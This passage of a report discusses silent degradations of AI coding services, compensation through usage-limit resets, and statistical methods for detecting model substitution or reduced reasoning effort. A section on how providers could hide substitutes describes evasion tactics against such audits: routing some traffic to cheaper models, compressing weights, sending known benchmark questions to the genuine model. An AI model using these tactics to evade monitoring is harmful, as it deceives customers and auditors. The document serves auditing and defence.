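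Companies also worry about giving away trade secrets. A rival could learn something from exact routing rules or thinking budgets, but users don't need those. Telling users "about a third less thinking and three points fewer tasks solved" reveals very little about how a system works. Companies don't usually treat test scores as secret either. Twelve of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index published evaluations of what their models can do. They have less reason to publish a score that has fallen, since a company that admits to a three-point loss may look worse than a competitor that lost five and kept quiet. That disadvantage will probably persist until customers demand the same figures from everyone or the law requires them.

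As in an A/B test, users who hear about a change may start to imagine faults, but people also imagine declines when no change is announced. One participant in the February discussion asked the OpenAI employee whether the feeling that models get worse after launch was just imagination. Users can also be right, as they were in January when they said that Extended had become worse. When nothing has changed, a company's best reply is to point to a complete log with no changes that week, which it can't do if it logs only some changes.

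The objection is strongest for safeguards. If Anthropic marks every answer it has limited, someone trying to build a rival model can reword a request until the mark disappears. Hidden limits deny them that signal and may waste their time. Wan and colleagues reject a similar argument about the security of model weights, noting that Anthropic and Google disclose how they guard against theft even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. That example supports publishing a general policy, but it is weak evidence for marking individual answers. Anthropic's own practice is better evidence, because it already showed users a notice when it blocked requests about cybersecurity and biology. A successful evasion there could do serious harm, so it is hard to see why Anthropic needed more secrecy against competitors. A provider can also tell users that it has limited an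 answer without revealing what triggered the limit. A determined attacker could still learn something from that notice, but an honest researcher would avoid unknowingly building on an answer that the provider has deliberately made worse.

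## Resetting usage limits as compensation

Besides explaining what went wrong, a company can compensate users for a fault by resetting their usage limits. When Anthropic explained Claude Code's faults on April 23, 2026, it also reset usage limits for all subscribers, returning their recorded usage to zero before the period ended. OpenAI has done the same for Codex users, sometimes to make up for a fault and sometimes to celebrate. A reset's value to each subscriber depends on how much of their allowance they have already used.

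### What a subscription meters

Most paid Claude plans have two usage limits that run at the same time, according to Anthropic. The five-hour limit starts with a user's first message and resets five hours later. The weekly limit resets at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to each account. A user who exhausts either one has to wait, upgrade or pay for extra use. According to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*, ChatGPT Plus has both kinds of limit for Codex, the Go plan has a monthly limit, and the Pro plans have only a weekly one.

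Under Anthropic's usage limits, each message uses allowance in proportion to the work of answering it, so long conversations, larger models and higher effort levels use it up sooner. Cached material counts for less until the cache expires, according to Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices*.

A fault can therefore use up a user's allowance faster even if the user asks for no more work than usual. Anthropic believes Claude Code's pruning bug did this to some subscribers by making their requests miss the cache.

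### What a $200 subscriber gets back

Anthropic's larger Max plan cost $200 a month in December 2025. As an illustration, if a usage allowance is worth what a subscriber pays for it, a week's allowance on that plan is worth about $46. At the same price, the subscriber would have paid about $309 for the 47 days between March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default effort, and April 20, when it removed the word limits.

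| Subscriber on the day of the reset | Allowance returned | Share of 47 days' fees |
|---|---|---|
| Has used 90% of the week's allowance | about $41 | 13% |
| Has used 10% | under $5 | 1.5% |
| Left in frustration | nothing | none |

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much less the service was worth during those weeks. If it was worth 10% less, the loss was about $31. The reset would more than cover that loss for the first subscriber but would cover only about 15% of it for the second.

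That split would be reasonable if the heaviest Claude Code users that week were also the people the faults hurt most. But someone might have used it little because they had lost patience and were trying a competitor.

The reset also came too late. Anthropic had fixed the pruning bug 13 days earlier, so for anyone who had installed the fix, the weekly allowance the bug drained had already refilled on schedule. A subscriber locked out for two days in early April got back only what they had used in the week of April 23, which might have been very little. A reset on the day of the fix would have matched the harm better.

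Customers who use Claude Code with an API key pay per token, so they paid for any extra processing. Anthropic announced no credit for them alongside the reset.

A reset also doesn't repair bad code or return the time users spent looking for the cause. At the average American wage that Sun and colleagues used, a lost eight-hour day costs $268, more than six times what the reset returned to the heaviest user in the table.

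### How a free reset can cost the user

Some resets also restart the week. OpenAI gives the example of a weekly period that should end on Friday but restarts on Tuesday. The next refill then comes the following Tuesday, and the Friday one no longer happens. For someone who would have used every allowance in full, the gain, measured in weekly allowances, is

share of the week still to run − share of the allowance still unused

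On the same $200 plan, this gives:

| Days left in the week | Allowance unused | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | gains about $28 |
| 3½ | 50% | nothing |
| 1 | 80% | loses about $30 |

A reset doesn't help a user who has spread their work evenly, because a full allowance for a full week allows the same daily use as half an allowance for half a week. It hurts a user who has saved, say, 80% of their allowance for a large job on the last day, because without the reset they could have used that 80% and had a full allowance the next day.

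Some users complained about free resets. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) quotes one who felt a "ping of disappointment" because an unexpected reset wasted the allowance they had saved, though they admitted the complaint was slightly entitled. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced resets that could be saved for later in response to users who planned their Codex use carefully, according to VeitB's *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex* (2026).

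A reset is much more useful when subscribers can choose when to apply it. They can use up the allowance on a big job early in the week, apply the saved reset and continue. Saved resets expire, however, and OpenAI doesn't replace one that a user forgets or applies by accident. It also sells resets to some Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains that a purchase pulls the normal weekly allowance forward instead of adding to it. The same is true of free resets that restart the week.

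If the company keeps the weekly schedule unchanged, nobody loses, but the returned allowance may be hard to use. Someone who has used 90% of the week's allowance gets back $41 worth of use, but may have only one day left to use it.

### Apologies and celebrations

*Why Did Codex Usage Limits Suddenly Reset?* (2026) collects OpenAI's Codex resets from February to May 2026. OpenAI gave users these benefits for quite different reasons:

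| Date | Benefit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Reset and temporarily doubled limits, according to users | Launch of the Codex desktop app |
| April 8 | Reset | Three million weekly users |
| April 28 | Reset for paid plans | A "good week" |
| May 15 | Reset | Faults OpenAI found after users' reports |
| November | One reset to save for later | Error in metering GPT-6.2 |

Sam Altman announced the April 8 reset himself, as Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026) reports.

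The November reset compensated users for the end of an accidental discount. OpenAI had been deducting too little allowance for use of its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models. After it fixed the error, users reached their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol than the week before. Barlow's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "the same work will use more of your plan's usage allowance". OpenAI did not charge for the difference retroactively, and it offered subscribers the reset as an apology, according to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026). The Chinese news report *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that business customers also got a faster mode free until the end of the year.

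Resets are a poor form of disclosure when they serve both purposes, because a user whose allowance suddenly refills can't tell whether OpenAI is celebrating or whether a fault spoiled last week's work. In the spring, a user complained on GitHub that Codex did not show which limits OpenAI had reset. OpenAI has since added a history of saved resets, but it leaves out automatic ones and doesn't give the reason for any reset. A dated line with the reason would be easy to add and would help developers decide whether to recheck last week's code.

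OpenAI also treats free resets as gifts. It calls them "discretionary promotional benefits", and its support staff do not investigate whether someone should have received one. Under this policy, a subscriber who lost allowance to a fault has no claim to a reset, even if OpenAI gave one to everyone after the previous fault.

### Remedies that reach more people

Unlike a reset, a refund would help subscribers who had barely used the product that week and those who had canceled. Returning 10% of 47 days' fees would give each $200-a-month subscriber about $31. The company would have to choose a percentage, which is hard to justify without publishing how much worse the service was. Companies probably prefer resets because a refund also costs cash, while a reset uses only the computation that subscribers go on to use.

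Credits fall in between. In November 2025, after fixing faults in how it tracked Codex tasks run on its servers, OpenAI granted $200 in credits to Plus and Pro users who had run such tasks in the past month, according to a staff message in *Codex using up MASSIVE credits*. The grant was well targeted and worth ten months' fees to a Plus subscriber paying $20 a month. But the credits expired on November 20, and OpenAI had not shown the date clearly in the product. In *Codex Credits Dissappearing*, a staff member explained that someone who had spent 1,000 of the 5,000 credits lost the other 4,000 at once, and acknowledged that this was "jarring".

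A provider can also return exactly the allowance that a fault consumed. In its government service, Anthropic does this automatically when a request fails on the service side before Claude starts responding. It could do the same for bugs like the one in April if it can identify from its logs which requests missed the cache because of the fault. Usage spent on bad answers is harder to return, because a provider can't tell from a log of tokens which answers were bad.

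Business customers can agree on a remedy with the provider before anything goes wrong. Ordinary cloud contracts provide credits when a service is available for less than a stated share of the time, but a model that responds promptly with worse answers still counts as available. A contract term on quality would need to specify an agreed set of tasks, the success rate measured at the start, and how far that rate must fall before the provider owes a credit or the customer may leave. It would have to cover the effort level and the product layer as well as the model.

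The task set has to be large. Suppose the parties test 200 tasks each month, and the results of one task in ten change between runs even when the service stays the same. The measured success rate would then fall by three points or more in about one test in ten by chance, and the provider would owe a credit roughly once a year even though the service had not changed. A larger task set, or a second test before any payment, would reduce these false alarms.

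### When the limits themselves change

A company can also save computation by changing usage limits. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026). Mendes reports in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* that on August 24 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex engineering, announced that the limit would return for Plus subscribers the next day.

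Sottiaux said the limit was returning because it spreads the load on OpenAI's chips, which lets the company keep weekly allowances generous, and because newer users were accidentally using up a whole week's allowance and then getting confused. He had mentioned the limit's return earlier and then postponed it. Subscribers knew what was changing, whom it affected and why, although one day was short notice for anyone in the middle of a project.

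Google told its subscribers much less. On December 1, 2026, Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind announced a usage-limit reset for all users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and the removal of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from its model menu. He did not give the size of the new allowance, according to EconoTimes' *Antigravity Quotas Reset as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon Exit* (2026).

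Subscribers to Google AI Ultra soon complained that their allowance had shrunk. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* that one subscriber who had tracked the larger plan's weekly allowance estimated that it had fallen about 40%, from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google AI Ultra Users Report a 40% Cut to Weekly Limits* that Google had neither confirmed nor explained a cut by December 6, and that it publishes no fixed weekly allowance for these plans.

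The 40% figure is one person's estimate, and other things changed at the same time. An introductory discount on Gemini 4 Carbon ended on November 30. If the discount had reduced how much Carbon counted against the allowance, its end could explain part of the drop. Removing the two models also left people with ones that use more tokens. Other subscribers on Reddit reported similar losses, so something probably changed, but without an official figure they can't tell how much of the loss came from a smaller allowance and how much from requests that use more of it.

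TechRadar's *'It is unacceptable'* reports that some users had just left ChatGPT because of the GPT-6.2 correction. Reaching a limit 40% faster is a smaller change than having the allowance cut by 40%. Users who reach a limit 40% faster get 29% less work from their allowance, while a 40% cut would make them reach the limit 67% faster.

A smaller allowance can also lead to worse answers. Suppose it covers 100 coding tasks at the average costs that Sun and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6-sol at xhigh effort. After a 40% cut, it covers 60. The subscriber can still do all 100, but only by running about half at low effort. For those tasks, the effect is the same as if the company had lowered the default effort, even though it has not changed the model or its settings.

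Companies have good reasons to adjust limits. The number of chips is fixed in the short run, and a provider can't save unused capacity for later. Cohen (2026), in *Beyond rate limits*, writes that if OpenAI simply raised its limits for Codex and its video product Sora, it would "run out of capacity to serve everyone". Anthropic reserves the right to change limits "at our discretion" to manage capacity. Willison explains that it restricted subscribers' use of Fable 5 because it wanted to know more about demand and its supply of chips before committing to a generous allowance. Companies can also loosen limits. According to ccclub.dev's *Claude Code limits, explained*, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit from its Ultra plan on November 1, 2026, and kept the price and weekly limits the same.

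A guaranteed fixed allowance would have to be low enough for the provider to honor in its busiest week, so most subscribers would get less in ordinary weeks. The provider could instead promise a minimum, label anything above it as temporary, and give notice before lowering the minimum. Subscribers could then plan around the minimum, and the provider could still vary the rest with demand.

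## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

Customers and researchers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can send the same requests every week and compare the responses. The simplest method is to repeat a set of tasks and track the score, although detecting a small drop takes many paid requests. Statistical tests compare the wording of the responses or their token probabilities, and the cheapest can detect a tiny change to a model for less than a dollar a year. However, these tests also detect harmless changes, and most of them test the API, not the products built on it.

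### The same tasks every day

In 2026 Marginlab, a group with no ties to the large AI companies, ran a public tracker for Claude Code. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker gave Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro each day and recorded how many it completed. Because the tracker ran the tasks in Claude Code itself, it could reveal faults in Anthropic's software that many benchmarks can't detect because they run the model in the tester's own software. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab as saying it always used the latest release.

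Marginlab treated each task as a coin toss with a fixed chance of success. On that assumption, a change in the pass rate is significant at the usual 5% level only if it reaches 13.8 percentage points over a day, 4.8 points over a week (350 runs) or 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 runs). If the true loss exactly equals the threshold, the measured loss will cross it only half the time. If about half of the tasks succeed, the pass rates on two consecutive days will differ by ten points or more about a third of the time, even if nothing has changed.

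Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots each day's pass rate with a 90% confidence interval. Even with no change over the 95 days, nine or ten of those intervals should miss the true rate, so people who look for a bad day will find one.

More runs would help, but they are expensive. Sun and colleagues measured a cost of $1.24 a run at xhigh effort, so 50 runs a day would cost about $22,600 a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper tracker, DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day but still stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

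### Comparing the wording of answers

An auditor who grades answers only as pass or fail learns very little about each one, even though it may be hundreds of words long. A compressed model might still solve a problem but phrase the solution differently, and a test that compares wording can detect this. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test. The auditor collects one set of answers from the service and another from a reference, then tests whether the same model could have produced both.

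What an auditor can detect depends on what they compare the service with. For an open model, the auditor can run the published weights and check whether the provider serves the model it names. For a closed model such as Claude, the auditor can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which shows whether it has changed but not whether it was the right model to begin with. The auditor can also check a relay, a third party that resells access to a model, against the maker's own API.

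In the main version of the test, the auditor sends 25 short passages from Wikipedia, asks for continuations of up to 50 tokens, and collects about ten answers to each. The agreement between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

average agreement within the first set + average agreement within the second set − 2 × average agreement between the sets

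If both sets come from the same model, answers agree as often between the sets as within them, so the statistic is close to zero. To estimate how much it varies by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute it each time. The auditor raises an alarm if the original statistic is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, which keeps false alarms at about 5%.

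In simulations with open models, Gao and colleagues' test detected compressed weights and watermarks (hidden patterns that let a provider recognize its text later) with a median power of 77.4%. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected the replacement of one model with another every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

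They then audited 31 endpoints (each an address where a provider serves one model) that nine companies offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They repeated each test ten times at a stricter 1% significance level, and the most expensive audit cost $0.93. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

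### One answer per prompt

A dishonest provider might notice repeated, unusual prompts and answer them with the model it advertises. To make this harder, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses ordinary requests and sends each one only once.

The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, and uses them to generate many answers to the same prompt locally. The test scores every answer, including the service's, by how the claimed model ranks its tokens. The most likely token has rank 1, the next most likely has rank 2, and so on. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. The position of the service's answer is the fraction of local answers with lower scores, so it is 0.30 if 30 of 100 score lower.

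If the service runs the claimed model, these positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute whose choices the claimed model finds odd will produce too many positions near 1. The auditor sorts the *n* positions from lowest to highest, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and measures their departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *rᵢ*]²

Zhu and colleagues' test flags a change at the 5% significance level. With the same number of paid requests, they found it more powerful than model equality testing at detecting compressed weights, further training, hidden jailbreak prompts and full model substitution. The test requires one paid answer per prompt, plus computing to generate the local answers. Outsiders can't use it on a closed model because they don't have the weights.

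### Tracking a single token

Both tests estimate a model's probabilities by sampling its text, which is slow. Suppose an update lowers the chance that an answer starts with "The" from 50% to 45%. An auditor who sees only text would need about 1,560 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which lets the auditor see the drop almost directly.

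In the December 2025 method from Chauvin and colleagues, an auditor sends the single letter "x" and requests one token with its log probabilities. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, because other users' requests affect the arithmetic on the server. The auditor therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests before and after a possible change, and takes the mean absolute difference across tokens. Randomly reassigning the requests to the two periods shows how large a difference chance could produce.

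To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models. Some versions differed from the original by a single step of further training on one conversation. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method, which uses log probabilities, scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. It reliably detected the single training step. Running it hourly at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, about a thousandth of the cost of model equality testing.

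They also monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Because nobody could confirm which alarms were right, they counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which fits an OpenAI employee's statement that the company does not change a model's weights or behavior in the API.

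The main weakness of this method is that it depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. The method can also miss a change that affects only how soon answers end, because the first token can stay the same.

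### Prompts on a knife edge

In February 2026 some of the same researchers published a method for services that don't reveal token probabilities (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. With the temperature, which controls how randomly the server picks tokens, set to zero, the server should always pick the most likely token. But when two are tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them, so the answer varies. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the service then gives the same token every time.

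As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change falls to zero if one token is the most likely, and grows without limit if two or more tie for most likely. The auditor therefore first has to find prompts that produce such ties. The researchers did this easily by trying single-token prompts three times each and keeping those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one suitable prompt on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how extensively they searched.

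The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if a token that used to appear is missing or a new one appears. With two tied tokens, three new requests will all return the same token a quarter of the time by chance (2 × (½)³), which causes far too many false alarms. Ten requests would reduce this to 0.2%. The full test instead sends five such prompts three times each and averages how much the token frequencies have shifted from those in 50 earlier answers. When monitoring real services, it also counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days.

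The table gives the cost of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | Sent each hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 100 questions with short answers | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, one 50-token answer each | $146 |
| Tied prompts | 5 prompts, three one-token answers each | $2.20 |
| Log probabilities | 1 letter, one token | $0.14 |

The tied prompts scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models. Model equality testing scored 0.88, but only when the researchers set its temperature to zero too and spent $67 a year. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. But some services, including two on Amazon's cloud, hide the model's reasoning, so an auditor never sees the first token the model generates.

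A small research group can afford to run these monitors permanently. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin says the team still monitors many APIs and is preparing a website with live results. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, by Leshin, Shah and colleagues (May 2026), presents another monitor, which also compares an endpoint's answers over time.

### How a provider could hide a substitute

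These methods work best when a provider makes the same change to every request. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a provider could avoid detection. If the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, most of the answers an auditor collects are genuine, and the difference between the two sets shrinks. Model equality testing can then do no better than chance, although many customers still get the wrong model.

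Compressed weights are also hard to detect, because the compressed model is so similar to the original. Cai and colleagues found that benchmark scores barely moved, and that programs trained to recognize a model by its style could not distinguish the compressed version from the original. Model equality testing had little power on smaller models, a less encouraging result than Gao and colleagues reported. A provider can also evade tests by sending well-known benchmark questions to the real model or by no longer returning log probabilities. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to outsiders reliably catches a provider determined to cheat, and they suggest hardware that can prove which model produced an answer.

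Some sellers make little effort to hide that they have substituted a different model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of relays in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 was running GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion weights.

### Honest services that fail the tests

Providers often add their own system prompt to a customer's request. This changes the wording of the answers even though the model is the same, so an auditor who compares wording can wrongly accuse an honest provider of substituting another model.

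In September 2026 Wang and colleagues showed that adding a system prompt can easily cause false alarms. They kept the weights and settings of five small open models fixed and added one of three system prompts: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The models never changed, so every alarm was false. Model equality testing raised an alarm in 10 of the 15 tests and the rank-based test in 8. With only the single space added, model equality testing raised an alarm for three of the five models. Fifteen tests are not many, but these rates are far above the 5% that both methods are supposed to guarantee. Repeating the audit wouldn't help, because the system prompt is there every time.

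The AgentProv method compares models by the tools they choose and ignores their wording. The auditor describes a simple job, such as sending an email, and offers several tools that would do it equally well. Models pick up stable preferences among such tools in training. The auditor repeats 20 such choices 50 times each and compares how often the service and the reference choose each tool. This takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar. In the main experiment, AgentProv told the two models apart in all 630 pairs. It raised one false alarm in the 15 tests with system prompts.

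AgentProv does worse when a provider mixes models. It failed to detect a mix in which half of the answers came from GPT-4o and half from the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-5.4, it missed a mix in which 60% of the answers came from the mini version. Wang and colleagues argue that a dishonest provider's gains are limited because it must still serve so many answers from the model it advertises, but a provider that ran half its traffic on a much cheaper model would still save a lot of money.

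The researchers also tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and model equality testing accepted one. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right, but token counts offered one independent clue. Providers report how many input tokens a request used, so an auditor who counts the tokens in the request can see whether the provider added any. Five of the nine endpoints reported extra tokens, and model equality testing rejected all five. Of those five, AgentProv rejected only the one with the most extra tokens, 25.

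Whether these are false alarms depends on what the auditor wants to know. The model is the one the provider named, so an accusation of substitution would be wrong. But a hidden system prompt can make answers worse, as Anthropic's word limits did in April 2026, and a customer would want to know about that too. AgentProv's insensitivity to system prompts therefore helps an auditor check a model's identity but makes it less suited to checking the quality of a service.

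### Allowing for honest differences

A month later, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to solve two of these problems at once in *API-TAIL*: partial substitution and honest differences in how providers run a model. They reasoned that an honest but unusual setting makes all of a provider's answers slightly unusual, while substituting a cheaper model on one request in ten makes a few answers very unusual.

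The auditor collects 200 answers to ordinary prompts and uses the claimed model's weights to score how surprising each one is:

*z* = Σ (*s* − *H*) / √(Σ *σ*²)

Here *s* is the surprise of each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* is the average surprise at that point under the model's probabilities, and *σ*² is the variance of that surprise. A *z* of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than a typical one. The auditor adjusts the temperature used in the calculation until the scores balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of a provider's settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit, the researchers ran the claimed model with 16 to 19 different settings that an honest provider might use and took the highest count they could reasonably expect from any of them. For short answers from the open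 model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and behavior. The false-alarm rate was below 1% on 23 of them and at most 6.9% on the rest. They then simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with a substitute. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. On short answers, neither of the two older tests detected the main substitutes at all when given the same allowance for honest settings. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API fees and takes two to eight minutes on one chip.

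The three combinations with lower power all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. In one of them, the audit detected nothing at 10%, even with 400 requests. This matters less for catching cost-cutting, because the older model is the same size and should cost about as much to run, but a customer who paid for the newer model's abilities would still lose out.

The method also depends on which settings the auditor accepts as honest. The researchers' list of acceptable settings includes weights compressed to four bits, even though this compression can measurably reduce accuracy. The list still didn't cover every honest provider. One provider openly documented that its endpoint adds its own system prompt, and the audit flagged that endpoint 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones.

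### A difference may be harmless or already disclosed

An alarm from any of these tests is a reason to investigate further, but it is not evidence that users are worse off. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a coding test. In one case that Chauvin and colleagues detected, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it turned numbers into text.

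An alarm also does not show that the provider failed to disclose the change. For one of the eight changes that the tied prompts revealed, Together AI had announced in its public changelog that requests for an older Mistral model would go to a newer one. Gao and colleagues found that only two of their nine providers, Together AI and Fireworks, disclosed methods that could alter answers. Together AI disclosed compression and passed every test. (Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded the company, which did not know about the study until its release.) Fireworks, which disclosed that it reuses stored answers, failed on one model.

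An auditor can deal with both problems by using a cheap monitor to decide when to run an expensive test. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so an auditor following one endpoint would need a full evaluation about once a year. Detecting a three-point loss takes about 870 tasks, which would cost roughly $1,080 at $1.24 a run. The auditor also has to run the same tasks before the change, because a closed model's old version may no longer be available afterwards.

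Checking whether the provider disclosed a change takes less work but may not produce an answer. The auditor can search the provider's release notes for an entry near the approximate date given by the monitor. If there is none, the auditor can only ask the provider. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

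### Why API tests would have missed the Claude Code faults

In March and April 2026 the weights and the API stayed the same while Claude Code got worse. A monitor that sent "x" to the API every hour would have found nothing, however sensitive it was. A tracker that runs tasks in the product has a better chance, but it would still have had trouble with two of the three faults:

| Fault | Test of the API | 50 coding tasks a day in Claude Code |
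|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, 34 days | Finds nothing | About 1,700 runs, so a loss of two or three points could show |
| Pruning bug, 15 days | Finds nothing | Finds nothing unless a session sits idle for an hour |
| Word limits, 4 days | Finds nothing | About 200 runs, so only a loss of about seven points could show |

The first row applies only if the tracker left the effort setting alone. A tracker that always set effort to high would also have missed the lower default. In the second row, the fault depends on users leaving sessions open and coming back to them. Real users do this, so logs of their work, such as those Stella Laurenzo analyzed, can reveal faults that a benchmark misses.

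A tracker also measures only what its own account receives. If a company tries a change on 1% of users, a tracker with one account has a 1% chance of getting it. With 100 accounts, at least one would probably get it, but that one account's results would barely affect the average, so the change would be hard to detect unless the tracker reported each account separately.

There may be a more direct method for Claude Code, because the program assembles each request on the user's computer. A programmer who recorded these requests and compared them across versions could probably have spotted the word limits on the first day, and perhaps the lower effort level and the missing reasoning. The comparison would show exactly what had changed, but not how much worse the answers were. This method doesn't work for ChatGPT on the web, where OpenAI adds the system prompt and chooses the model on its own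 servers.

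## Checking that paid-for reasoning effort is delivered

A customer can confirm a model's identity and still not know how much reasoning it did. The same weights serve every effort level, so the right model still answers if someone quietly switches a request from high effort to low. The customer doesn't see the reasoning. The token count and waiting time give some indication of its length, but the company that may have shortened it controls both.

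Relays can change the effort level most easily. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, changed the effort level in requests to models from four major providers. The providers processed these requests normally and didn't indicate which level the model had used. A relay's incentives, like a provider's, depend on its billing. It gains from lowering the level if it charges a flat fee, and from raising it if it adds a markup to each token.

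An earlier auditing tool, IRIS, leaves effort out on the reasoning that a relay paid by the token gains nothing from changing it and that the change would show in the token count. Zhang and colleagues object that this assumes relays report token counts honestly. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that assumption in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They sent identical requests to relays and official APIs, and five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens. At the six services where they could see account balances, the charges matched the reported usage to the cent, even at one that reported extra tokens. A bill that matches reported usage can therefore still include tokens the customer never sent. Customers can compare input counts with the official API, but comparing reasoning tokens is much harder because their number varies from run to run.

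### Effort as a credence good

Sun and colleagues point out that reasoning effort is a credence good, a type of purchase that Michael Darby and Edi Karni described in 1973. Customers are therefore as exposed to cheating as car owners paying for repairs.

A seller of reasoning can cheat by running a high-effort request at low effort, doing unnecessary work by running a low-effort request at high effort, or billing for thinking that never happened. Each needs its own check, because a method that catches one may miss the others.

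Customers who can test an answer depend less on the effort label. They can start at the lowest effort and move up only when the answer fails the test. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, this did at least as well as always using the highest level, on every model and benchmark. But the experiments used each benchmark's own scoring to decide when an answer had failed, and few customers have such a reliable test. A customer whose relay runs every level at low effort would also move up through all the levels and pay for each one. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning charges should be verifiable.

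### The same puzzle at two levels

SWAP, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, compares a service's answers at two effort levels. The auditor generates a new puzzle and sends it twice, once at the level the customer pays for and once at a lower level, with a coin toss deciding the order. A program scores both answers, and the auditor records a win if the answer from the paid-for level scores higher, a loss if it scores lower, and a tie if the scores are equal.

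Many of the puzzles come from Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing stones from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last stone wins. One puzzle has heaps of 8, 21, 33 and 61. Taking one stone from the heap of 21 is a winning move, and a program can verify this by writing the remaining heaps in binary and checking that every column contains an even number of ones. The heap sizes change from puzzle to puzzle, so the relay can't store answers in advance. Other puzzles involve arithmetic with large numbers or counting arrangements of letters. For each model, the researchers choose a puzzle type and difficulty at which the lower level starts to make mistakes and the paid level is still usually right.

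The test's null hypothesis, which the data must refute, is that the relay is cheating. If the relay runs both requests at low effort, turns thinking off for both, or sends both to a weaker model, the same process produces both answers, so a win is exactly as likely as a loss. A long run of wins is therefore evidence that the relay treats the paid request better.

Most tests of a model's identity assume that the service is honest and limit how often an honest service fails. SWAP assumes the service is cheating and limits how often a cheating service passes, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how often an honest relay fails.

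### Seven straight wins

SWAP uses imaginary bets to turn wins and losses into evidence. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each puzzle, stakes a fraction *f* of their current money on the paid answer. A win multiplies the money by 1 + *f*, a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If wins and losses are equally likely, the gambler's money doesn't grow on average, whatever the fraction.

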